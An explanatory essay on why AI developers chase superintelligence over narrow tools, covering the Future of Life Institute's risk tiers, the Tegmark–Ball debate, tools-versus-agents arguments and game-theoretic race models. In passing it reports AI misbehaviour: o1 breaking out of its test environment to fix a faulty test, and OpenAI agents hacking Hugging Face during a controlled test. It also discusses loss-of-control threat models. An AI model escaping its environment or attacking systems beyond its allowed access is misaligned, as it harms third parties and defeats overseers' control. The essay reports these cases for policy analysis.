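# Why AI developers pursue superintelligence rather than narrow products, and how safety standards would change what they build

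## What developers choose between, and what a safety standard is

AI companies divide their money, computing power and staff between narrow systems and general models. A narrow system does one task or serves one field, such as recognising speech or predicting the shape of a protein. A general model handles many kinds of task, and its maker can sell it through many products. The largest developers have put most of their effort into general models, and several say they want to build AI that matches or far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Some critics attribute this partly to the lack of binding safety standards. They expect that if developers had to show that a system was safe before selling it, as drug companies must, money and talent would move toward more limited tools that people can control.

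Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general models. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Several Chinese companies are close behind, of which DeepSeek is the best known. As of late 2026, a single leading model can hold a conversation, analyse images, write and run software, and work through advanced science and mathematics. With the right tools, it can work for hours without human intervention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which uses data up to May 2026, rates the company's models as good as or better than skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but much worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

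### Breadth, ability and autonomy

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre separates narrow from general AI by how predictable a system's scope is. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and proposes tiers of regulation by risk. A chess program may find a move that no human could foresee, but it will only play chess. General models have no such boundary because of how companies train them. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The text comes from people doing many different tasks, so a model that predicts it well has to pick up much of what those tasks require. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, acquired abilities this way that its trainers neither intended nor predicted. Anyone writing a safety test for a general model therefore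 has to guess at some of what to test, unlike someone testing a chess program.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, but the definitions differ on points that would matter in a statute. OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes independence part of the definition. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, leave it out. This Google DeepMind team grades general systems by how they compare with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks: "competent" at the 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th, "exceptional" at the 99th. Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, sits at the top of their scale, where a system beats every human across a wide range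 of tasks. Aguirre sets the bar higher still and requires it to beat the combined expertise of humanity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has stopped treating AGI as a single moment at all, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

Ability, breadth and autonomy can vary separately. Morris and colleagues class AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as superhuman and narrow. They give autonomy its own scale, from a tool under full human control to an agent that acts alone. A more capable model makes the higher settings possible, but its designers can still choose a lower one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score real systems from 0 to 5. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic chat model with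 access to tools, gets 3 for each. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, gets 3 for autonomy and 1 for generality. These scores are judgements, but it is hard to dispute that the car is more independent than the chatbot and can do far fewer things. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that the same model's profile can change greatly with the tools and setting around it. Developers therefore fix part of a system's autonomy after training, and a rule about autonomy could apply without changing how the model is trained.

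Researchers still disagree about how finely to grade breadth. Morris and colleagues use two categories, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees and propose five, from mastery of a single game to the whole range of human cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, sets out both schemes. Neither would give a regulator much to use yet, so the drafters of a law that took effect at "AGI" would have to devise their own measure. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must master, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that their framework has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the tests behind them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the framework, acknowledges that existing tests miss part of human cognition and lack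 sound comparisons with human performance.

Tool AI is a different sort of category, defined by control rather than breadth. Aguirre uses the term for AI, including fairly general AI, that people can reliably control and that assists rather than replaces them. In the *Engineering the future* chapter of Keep the Future Human, the least worrying systems have a high degree of only one of three properties, which are autonomy, breadth and capability. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither broad nor very capable, a small language model is broad but weak and passive, and AlphaGo is highly capable but only at Go. Systems with two of the properties need much more care, and Aguirre would keep developers from building anything with all three.

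"Control" has a demanding meaning in that chapter. People must stay central to the important decisions, and when a system acts by itself, its maker must supply a guarantee that includes a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The chapter favours mathematical proof, which it acknowledges works today only for quite short programs and simple properties. Standards are thus predicted to cause two separate shifts, one toward tool AI and one toward narrow systems, and either could happen without the other.

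### Three worked examples

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. Both the model and the product are narrow, but narrow systems can be highly capable: Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold above the world's top scientists at this task. Google DeepMind, which built it, also trains the general model Gemini, so developers can pursue both kinds of system. A safety standard could change how they divide additional money and chips between the two.

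Claude Code, a programming assistant that Anthropic launched as a research preview in February 2025, runs on Claude, the same general model that Anthropic sells for conversation, analysis and other uses. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, during which the company went through several generations of the general model. Another Claude model judged which tasks succeeded, and some of the gain may come from better software around the model or from changes in the work people gave it. Even so, customers buy a specialised product, and much of its improvement comes from new general models. Revenue from that product then raises the return on training a broader model.

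For this reason, a useful product is poor evidence that its developer is pursuing narrow AI. A company could sell fifty specialised assistants, for lawyers, nurses, accountants and so on, all built on one general model. Another chapter of Keep the Future Human says general systems are commercially attractive because a firm can try every sector at once instead of picking one. An observer would have to look at what a developer trains to learn whether it has turned toward narrow AI.

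The coding assistant also shows how a product can move from one category to another. Aguirre lists advanced coding assistants as an example of tool AI. That fitted well in early 2025, because programmers read and steered most of what the assistants produced. By 2026, according to Anthropic, agents could run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. Humans were making a smaller share of the decisions, although the product's name and market hadn't changed.

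An automated AI researcher is the furthest of the three from a consumer product. It would be general, because research mixes reading, programming, mathematics and judgement. It would also work with high autonomy, and its most valuable user would be the company that built it. OpenAI's stated goal is "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Anthropic has published an early demonstration in which its staff gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours, with about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and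 written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, so the experiment is better evidence that agents can carry out research than that they can direct it. Recursive self-improvement would mean such systems designing and training their own successors with little or no human involvement. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

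### What to train, what to use in-house, what to release

A developer makes three decisions about a model. It decides what to train, and training uses most of its scarce computing power and determines what the model can do. It decides what to use internally, for example to write its software or run its experiments. And it decides what to release, to whom and with what restrictions. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, because AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour and a company that automates their work can widen its lead. They also predict that companies will hold some systems back from sale altogether. That is still a forecast, and outsiders know very little about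 what companies run in-house.

The systems a company uses internally can also differ from the versions it sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies keep for their own research. An internal system may read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

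A rule can cover one of the three decisions but not the others. Kwon and Casper show that most AI rules borrow from product law the assumption that danger begins when a product reaches the market, though some, including California's, mention internal use. Oversight in other fields starts earlier. American drug companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing, and nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. If a law stopped a developer from selling an automated researcher but didn't address internal use, the developer would lose the sales but could still use the researcher to build the next model. A law that capped training would prevent both the sale and the internal use of any model above the cap.

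The decisions do affect one another through money. A developer that cannot sell a general model has less revenue to train the next one, so a rule that restricts release can also reduce training. This effect is weaker when the company can collect more of the model's value without selling it, and for an automated researcher that share could be very large.

### Kinds of safety standard

A binding safety standard is a legal requirement on a system or developer, enforced by a penalty or a ban on sale. People also use "safety standard" more loosely for anything from a label to a prohibition, which affect firms in quite different ways.

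| Kind | How it acts on the firm | Decision it mostly reaches | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | The firm must publish or report certain facts, but may still build and sell | Whichever the law asks about | The ingredient list on packaged food |
| Mandatory testing | The firm must carry out set checks, or let an outsider do so | Usually release | A British landlord's yearly gas safety check |
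| Approval rule | The firm may not sell until it has shown an authority that the product is safe | Release, and the trials leading up to it | Prescription medicines |
| Capability threshold | Extra safeguards fall due at a measured level of ability | Any of the three | The fuller licence that riders need for a powerful motorcycle |
| Waiting period | The firm must let a fixed time pass before it acts | Release, or the start of training | The days between buying and collecting a handgun in some US states |
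| Limit on computing power | The firm may not exceed a set amount of calculation | Training, and sometimes running the model | Caps on buying cold remedies that contain an ingredient of methamphetamine |
| Liability for harm | The firm pays for damage afterwards | All three, through expected cost | Compensation from the maker of a faulty ladder |
| Voluntary pledge | The firm promises, usually with no legal penalty for breaking its word | Whichever the firm names | A food company's promise not to advertise sweets to children |

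Real proposals combine several of these. Aguirre would make developers report how much computing power they use, cap that amount, and require guarantees of safety and control before anyone develops or deploys the most dangerous systems. He would also make developers strictly liable for AI that combines high autonomy, breadth and ability, which means they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Makers of more limited systems would be shielded from this liability. He favors regulating computing power partly because people can count it, unlike generality. He estimates that, as of early 2025, training a leading model took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 arithmetic operations.

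A standard's form does not determine whether it is legally binding. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set capability thresholds with matching safeguards, but it was a company policy, not a law. Liability is hard to classify because it forbids nothing in advance. It makes developers pay for harm they cause, and a developer that expects huge profits, or expects to be bankrupt before any claim arrives, may go ahead anyway.

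An approval rule most directly affects the choice between narrow and general AI, because all sales revenue then depends on the pass probability, the chance that a given system would meet the standard. A narrow system's predictable scope should make its safety easier to demonstrate, but a narrow system can still fail. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the Waymo car above the general chatbots for its power to affect the world, because its mistakes happen on real roads and some are irreversible. A sensible regulator would refuse a model built only to design toxic molecules, even though it would be narrower than the car.

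## The argument that binding standards would turn developers toward controllable tools

The case for such standards comes mainly from Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, and from his colleague Aguirre. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, put an early version to US senators. He asked Congress to make developers of highly capable general models prove them suitable before deployment, and to grant no licence at all, even for development, to AI that people cannot control. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) condensed the case into a few pages and a table of risk tiers. Aguirre's essay, published a month later, added detailed rules on computing power and liability. Put together, the argument has five premises:

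1. Developers do not at present have to show anyone that an AI system is safe before they release it.
2. Binding standards would put that burden on them, as the law already does for makers of drugs and aircraft.
3. Makers of controllable tools could meet such standards. Makers of superintelligence could not, because nobody knows how to control it.
4. Companies would then compete to be first to pass, and would put their money and talent into systems that can.
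5. People would lose little by this, because tools can supply most of the benefits they want from AI.

The premise about benefits gives the public a reason to welcome controllable tools, while the other premises are used to predict what companies would build. Companies choose products based on expected earnings, so they may still build a more profitable general system instead of a tool that serves the public well.

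### A law that does not name superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* announced a much blunter text, the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi, reports the institute's own polling, in which 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. Tegmark says that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence.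 He appears to have subtracted the 5 per cent from 100, which would count everyone who was undecided or wanted something milder as an opponent of the race.

The statement prompted a two-hour debate between Tegmark and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Superintelligence*. Ball objected that a ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any definition would cover systems worth having. He imagined a model that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, writes code and reasons about law better than anyone alive, and speeds up AI research. He expects something like it by about 2030 and doesn't think it would necessarily be dangerous, but many definitions of superintelligence would cover it. He said legislators would in practice end up permitting GPT-6 and forbidding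 GPT-7.

Tegmark replied that the law can leave superintelligence undefined. It would instead list outcomes that society refuses to accept, such as a system overthrowing the government or teaching terrorists to make biological weapons. The company would have to show independent experts that the chance of each was acceptably small, and if it couldn't, the regulator would tell it to come back when it could. Drug law works in roughly this way. The regulator makes companies measure side effects in general and then weighs them against the benefits, so it doesn't need a separate ban on medicines that cause one particular birth defect. Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He said that it had harmed over 100,000 American babies. In fact, US regulators never approved it for sale and most of the harm occurred in other countries, which supports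 his argument better than his version does.

Under this design, superintelligence would be banned only because the general rule requires a safety case and nobody can yet make one for it. Ball's mathematical model could be sold if its maker made that case. Definitions would still be difficult, because somebody has to list the harms and decide which systems face which test, and "overthrowing the government" is harder to measure in a laboratory than to name. Tegmark treats the vagueness of the October statement as deliberate. In his view, the public first agrees that there should be some limit, and experts then draft the wording.

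### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

The institute assigns each system a tier by counting how many of the three properties that Aguirre uses to define AGI are "strong" in it, although a separate limit on computing power overrides the count. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or take complex actions in the world without significant human oversight, as a self-driving car does. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks the system wasn't deliberately trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best, and a general model has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

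| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong property | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One strong property | Nothing | National authorities audit the system, including by trying to make it misbehave |
| 2 | Two strong properties | The developer registers with its national authority | Authorities approve the company's numerical bound on the risk of major harm |
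| 3 | All three | The authority approves a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a mathematical proof that the system meets its specifications, including control, a permanent off-switch and resistance to misuse |
| 4 | More than 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second when running | No training until an international agreement lifts the cap | No deployment until then either |

AlphaFold goes into Tier 1 because intelligence is its only strong property. Google DeepMind would have to let national authorities audit it before deployment but would have no obligations to them before training. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, works through a problem in steps before answering. It goes into Tier 2 because it is general and reasons at expert level. GPT-3, its much weaker predecessor from 2020, was just as general but not competent enough to count as strongly intelligent, so it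 also belongs in Tier 1.

Under such a standard, OpenAI would have needed a defensible estimate of o3's risk of major harm. The institute bases this requirement on the nuclear industry, where it says a plant's owner must show that the yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. In the debate, Tegmark put the limit at one in ten thousand. Nuclear engineers can estimate this risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but a language model has no comparable list of parts. The institute points to promising research on quantitative guarantees for AI but not to any developer that has produced one. If no developer can produce one, the standard would block general tools as well as superintelligence, and most of the products that passed would be narrow.

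Aguirre sets out nearly the same tiers, but in Tier 3 he asks for a safety case that guarantees a bounded risk of major harm, without insisting on a mathematical proof. He also counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it so. Developers can wrap a reasoning model in software that lets it take actions, so his wording could put o3 in a higher tier. The coding agents of 2026 probably have all three properties under either wording.

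If applied to the products of 2026, the institute's tiers would hold back software that programmers already use every day, until its makers could supply proofs that nobody yet knows how to write. The standards would therefore affect more than Tegmark said in the debate. He said they would noticeably slow only the race to superintelligence, while medicine, self-driving cars and other tools flourished.

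The argument is also partly circular. The institute defines tool AI as AI that people can control with the degree of assurance its tier requires, so by definition tools pass and any system that fails isn't a tool. This leaves open how many useful systems would pass and how many would fail.

### Drug-style approval for a general technology

Tegmark often says that American law regulates sandwiches more strictly than superintelligence, since an inspector has to check a restaurant's kitchen before it opens. Ball answered that a company that recklessly releases a harmful system already faces civil suits, but he granted that lawsuits work badly for catastrophes. If someone used a model to start a pandemic that caused $100 trillion in damage, the victims would bankrupt the developer and recover almost nothing. The two men therefore largely agree about the present burden of proof, but they disagree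 about whether to add a rule requiring prior approval for the cases lawsuits handle badly.

Ball's main objection to such a rule is that regulators need positive statements to check. Aviation authorities ask a manufacturer to show, for instance, that the turbine blades have a certain chemistry and that their maker manages risk properly, rather than to prove that a plane will never crash. A general model has no fixed use, so there is no obvious set of statements that would show it is safe. Its regulator would need either a very narrow remit or an enormous one, and Ball expects democratic politics to produce the latter. Professions and industries that stood to lose from AI would press for a test of its effect on jobs, which a useful model might fail.

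Tegmark replied that companies, not officials, would work out how to meet a general target. An aircraft maker that has to show how many hours its planes fly between failures will find reliable suppliers out of self-interest. A drug maker that can't show its antibiotic is safe with lead in it will try removing the lead. This is a fair answer to the worry that officials would design the products, but it doesn't address the length of the list of harms, which Tegmark plans to extend. He told Canadian MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that he would begin with child safety because it is politically winnable, then add biological weapons and loss of control once that set a precedent. Others could use the same precedent to add job losses. A child-safety standard alone would also do little to move developers from general models to narrow ones, since a general chatbot with good filters could meet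 it.

Ball prefers to let standards grow out of experience. Governments didn't license computers or transistors themselves, although people have done harm with both, but put controls at specific points downstream. He had worked on one such control, which requires DNA synthesis companies to check whether a customer is ordering part of a pathogen. He expects controls on AI to develop over a decade or more, first through the courts, then through voluntary technical standards and finally through statutes. He argued that rules written too early lock in today's assumptions. The US drug regulator, for example, relies on company trials that measure average results across large populations. Such trials are poorly suited to treatments designed for one person's cancer, but those who profit from them resist change.

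He supports some AI laws. In 2024 he objected to a California bill on catastrophic risks, when he doubted that the next models would be dangerous. He supported a narrower bill, SB 53, after OpenAI's o1 showed that step-by-step reasoning sharply improved performance in biology and hacking.

Tegmark agreed that learning from accidents had worked for cars and fire, but he thinks it stops working when a technology is so powerful that even one accident is too many. That is why hydrogen bomb sales are banned rather than left to lawsuits afterward. Ball's method can work if smaller harms from AI give visible warning, but Tegmark's fits better if the first serious loss of control is permanent, because there would be no chance to correct the mistake.

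Tegmark and Ball came closest to agreeing on a much smaller rule. Tegmark would be happy to start with a single requirement, a good quantitative case that a model won't overthrow the US government. Ball said he wouldn't support a law under which the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he wouldn't be very worried by it either. He assumed the models would pass. When pressed, he put the probability of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction at about 0.01 per cent, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90 per cent if regulation stays absent. He cited a calculation by his MIT group in which a leading method of supervising superintelligence failed 92 per cent of the time in the most optimistic scenario. An improvised number and a model of one control method are both weak evidence. The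 gap between their estimates explains much of their disagreement over policy, and Liron Shapira, who hosted the debate, thinks it explains all of it. But Ball's worry about interest groups would remain even if he thought the danger far greater.

Ball regards AI as a national security priority and thinks the United States would be badly hurt if it slowed down while other countries did not. Tegmark distinguishes the race for economic and military strength, which a country wins with tools it can control, from the race to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He expects China's leaders to stay out of the second race because they would lose power too. His evidence is mostly a story from Elon Musk, who says he warned senior Chinese officials of this in 2023, shortly before China issued AI rules, but the timing can't show what caused the rules. A larger problem is that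 both races use much of the same equipment and the same general models until quite late. A government that wanted the best tools would therefore have reason to stop just short of superintelligence and to suspect its rival of building it.

### Whether tools can compete with agents

Even with no foreign rival, customers may prefer AI that acts by itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents on both cost and intelligence. Gwern uses "tool" more narrowly than Tegmark does, to mean an AI that only works out answers, while people review them and carry out every action.

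The argument that human checking holds back faster AI rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If human checking takes up a share *h* of the total time, the whole process can't run more than 1/*h* times as fast as before, however fast the AI becomes. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an algorithm that took no time could only double the system's speed. The better the AI gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person, who may also become worse at checking through lack of practice. Something similar happened in chess, where strong players first used programs to catch their blunders, then chose among moves that programs suggested, and by about 2007 were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

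Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. Unlike a system that passively receives its data, an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, what to look up and which experiment to run next. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act and just answer the question. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance and leaves out the cost of establishing that the agent is safe.

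*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, doubts that developers can simply choose to make tools, because training a model to be more effective tends to make it more persistent in pursuing a goal. It cites o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. *Tools want to become agents* similarly argues that if people ask a powerful tool for the best plan to achieve something, the best plan may be to set the tool itself to work as an agent. Aguirre concedes part of this in a footnote, writing that pushing hard on any one of his three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that isn't also easy to turn autonomous. He suggests limiting how far ahead models can plan, or training them only to answer questions.

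Coding assistants fit Gwern's prediction well, since they moved over several years from suggesting lines to working alone, but they did so in a market that didn't require approval. Gwern accepts that regulation may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". An agent that can't get a licence earns nothing from lawful sales, however fast it is. Tegmark's kind of tool also doesn't need a person in every decision, since he counts self-driving cars among the tools he wants. Gwern's argument is better read as a forecast of how hard a standard would be to maintain. As agents improve, a company gains more by selling one from another country, describing it as only an assistant, or keeping it in-house.

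This pressure complicates the prediction that companies would compete to pass safety tests. Tegmark guesses that AI companies spend about 1 per cent of their budgets on safety. He compares them with drug companies, which spend far more on clinical trials because the first to gain approval makes a great deal of money. The comparison holds if a company has a realistic chance of passing and can't earn as much some other way. But a company could also lobby for an easier test, or build systems that it never submits.

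### Harm from tools, and harm before any sale

A system under firm human control can still do great damage if the human intends it. Aguirre compares tool AI to a chainsaw, which isn't safe but, unlike a pet tiger, won't act against its owner. He discusses harms such as help with chemical weapons, mass impersonation and fraud, lost jobs, and advertising that adapts to each person's weaknesses. On whether society can manage tools this powerful, he answers "a clear...maybe". He would restrict the public release of powerful models because users can remove the built-in safeguards.

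Counting properties puts some dangerous systems in too low a tier. An expert virology system might be narrow and passive, which would leave it in Tier 1 beside AlphaFold. Aguirre says such a system should probably go higher, and Tegmark told Ball that advanced AI for designing proteins or DNA should face closer scrutiny. These corrections are sensible, but they require a regulator to judge how dangerous a subject is as well as how broad or independent the system is.

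Harm can also occur before a product exists. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experimental agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other firms during what was supposed to be a controlled test, as Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* recounts. Tegmark called the episode a canary in the coal mine. A rule that applied only when OpenAI offered the agents for sale would have taken effect too late to prevent the hacks. Kwon and Casper found the same gap in most existing AI rules. Approval tests have a similar gap because, as Ball pointed out, researchers must build a system, or large parts of it, to discover whether it is safe. Aguirre adds that a company that has spent heavily on a finished system will be under great pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal it.

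Tegmark's popular version of the argument, which compares AI to sandwiches and medicines, concerns the sale of products. His fuller answer draws on research into dangerous viruses, for which governments require special facilities and approval before an experiment begins. He thinks AI systems that improve themselves should be regulated at least as strictly. The tiers apply this idea at the top level, where a developer must get its plan approved before training starts. Aguirre's strict liability would cover creating and operating the most dangerous systems, so a company could be liable even for a system it never released. He would also let a judge order a halt to training.

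The rules for the lower tiers still have gaps. A company could train and study a Tier 2 model after only registering it, and it is unclear from the institute's table whether use by the developer's own staff counts as deployment. Because a general model's abilities are hard to predict, a developer may learn only after training that its model belonged in Tier 3, when it is too late for prior approval.

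### What people would give up

The institute claims that tools can deliver almost all the benefits that supporters of AGI promise. AlphaFold is its best example. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, so a very valuable scientific tool can need far less computing than a general model. He also quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thought that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of strong economic growth without larger models.

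Some valuable tasks that look narrow require broad knowledge. Aguirre acknowledges that a self-driving car, for example, needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road. He expects many good tools to fall between narrow and general, such as a model trained with half its budget on general knowledge and half on one field. He accepts that cures for disease would come later without AGI and considers this a real drawback. He argues that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits after a delay, whereas a failed attempt at AGI might rule them out permanently, though people who are seriously ill now have more reason than most to dispute this argument.

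A tool that makes a biologist more productive may be worth a great deal to society and still earn its developer less than a system that does the biologist's job. Aguirre himself says that developers hope to capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion yearly output by automating human labour.

### Gates or a barrier

Not everyone who wants to regulate superintelligence wants to prevent it. Key4biz's *Max Tegmark, chi è il fisico del MIT che vuole fermare l’AI* describes a split within AI safety between researchers trying to make AGI safe and those who think it better not to build it. Many in the first camp see standards as conditions to meet at each step towards more powerful AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow their progress, let outside evaluators work inside them and agree on shared safety standards. LBC's *Tech giants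 pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman and Musk backed him, though Musk didn't explicitly commit his company to the evaluators. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, would let developers pass each capability threshold once they had demonstrated sufficient safeguards, and would also limit how far superintelligence may exceed people.

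The stated positions are closer than the slogans. The October 2025 statement allows for lifting the prohibition, and Aguirre writes that humanity may one day choose to build an AGI that it can genuinely control. Not all developers now treat superintelligence as unavoidable, either. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has urged the industry to rethink that assumption, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

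The two sides disagree about what evidence developers should need before they go ahead, and who should judge it. The institute wants proof of control for the most powerful systems and, in its statement, also calls for public consent. OpenAI expects any standard to involve some judgement, and proposes that the first threshold should depend on whether people can monitor what a model does. The two sides also expect very different delays. Tegmark talks about waiting 20 years, while the companies want to keep improving their models as their safeguards improve.

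How long developers expect the standards to delay them would strongly affect what they build. A company that thinks it can clear the next threshold within a year has good reason to keep training general models and spend more on safeguards. One that expects to wait 20 years needs something else to sell in the meantime, which makes controllable tools much more attractive.

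## Formal models of why firms race

Economists use game theory to study the pressure to race, working out what each firm would choose given its rivals' choices. The game below has two firms and uses made-up numbers to illustrate the reasoning.

Each firm either makes controllable tools or races to build superintelligence. If both make tools, each earns 10. If one races alone, it earns 40 and the other earns only 2, because most of the tool maker's customers switch to the more general system. If both race, they split the market and earn 15 each. Racing also risks a catastrophe that would cost each firm 60, including a firm that made only tools. The probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent if one firm races and 20 per cent if both do.

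Each firm's expected loss from the catastrophe is therefore 6 with one racer (10 per cent of 60) and 12 with two. A lone racer nets 40 − 6 = 34, and the tool maker nets 2 − 6 = −4. If both race, each nets 15 − 12 = 3. The table lists firm A's result first.

| | Firm B makes tools | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A makes tools** | 10, 10 | −4, 34 |
| **Firm A races** | 34, −4 | 3, 3 |

If B makes tools, A gets 10 from making tools and 34 from racing. If B races, A gets −4 from making tools and 3 from racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both firms therefore race and get 3 each, although they would get 10 each if both made tools. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither firm can do better by changing only its own choice. Both firms know the odds of catastrophe exactly, so they don't race out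 of ignorance of the danger. A simple agreement to make tools would not hold, because each firm would gain 24 by breaking it while the other kept it.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Developers also choose how carefully to race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the risk of what the authors call doom but delays AGI. They assume that firms see enormous value in being first and that a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whoever caused it.

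In this model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms join the race. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. The model keeps the industry's total resources fixed as the number of firms grows, so the extra danger comes from dividing the same resources among more competitors, not from extra money or chips.

The model also has a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for firms, yet they still race. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

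The two-firm game has the same outcome if the catastrophe costs each firm 100 instead of 60. Two racers then net 15 − 20 = −5 each, while a firm that switched to tools as its rival raced would net 2 − 10 = −8. Both choices lose money on average, but racing loses less. The authors think this may explain why some AI executives warn about the technology, ask for regulation and still invest billions in it. Executives who sincerely believe their own company is the most careful could act the same way, so this conduct is weak evidence for the model.

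Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on its safety reverses at the critical market size. With few competitors, firms may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to make AGI less dangerous. A limit on chips could therefore delay AGI but make it riskier when it arrives, if few firms are racing.

### What one firm's commitment can do

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that one firm can slow the others by credibly committing to more safety and less speed. Each firm sets its pace partly in response to its rivals, so when one slows, the others have less reason to hurry. All the firms can end up better off, including the one that committed.

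One firm's restraint fails in the two-firm game. If A binds itself to making tools, B still races, because racing gives it 34 instead of 10, and A ends up with −4. B can only race or not race, and racing is its best reply to anything A does. Restraint by one firm works better when rivals can slow down by degrees and have some reason to do so.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a result between these two. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing labs cross this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three kept to the pace that was best for them jointly, it would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, but by less, and the industry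 gets only part of the reduction in risk. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so Gan's figures describe what would follow from that scenario and aren't forecasts.

Rivals also have to believe the commitment. A firm that publicly promised to make tools but secretly raced would earn 34 in the two-firm game as long as its rival trusted it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. When a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. A public promise that covered only releases would therefore do little to reassure rivals.

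### Racing to the Precipice

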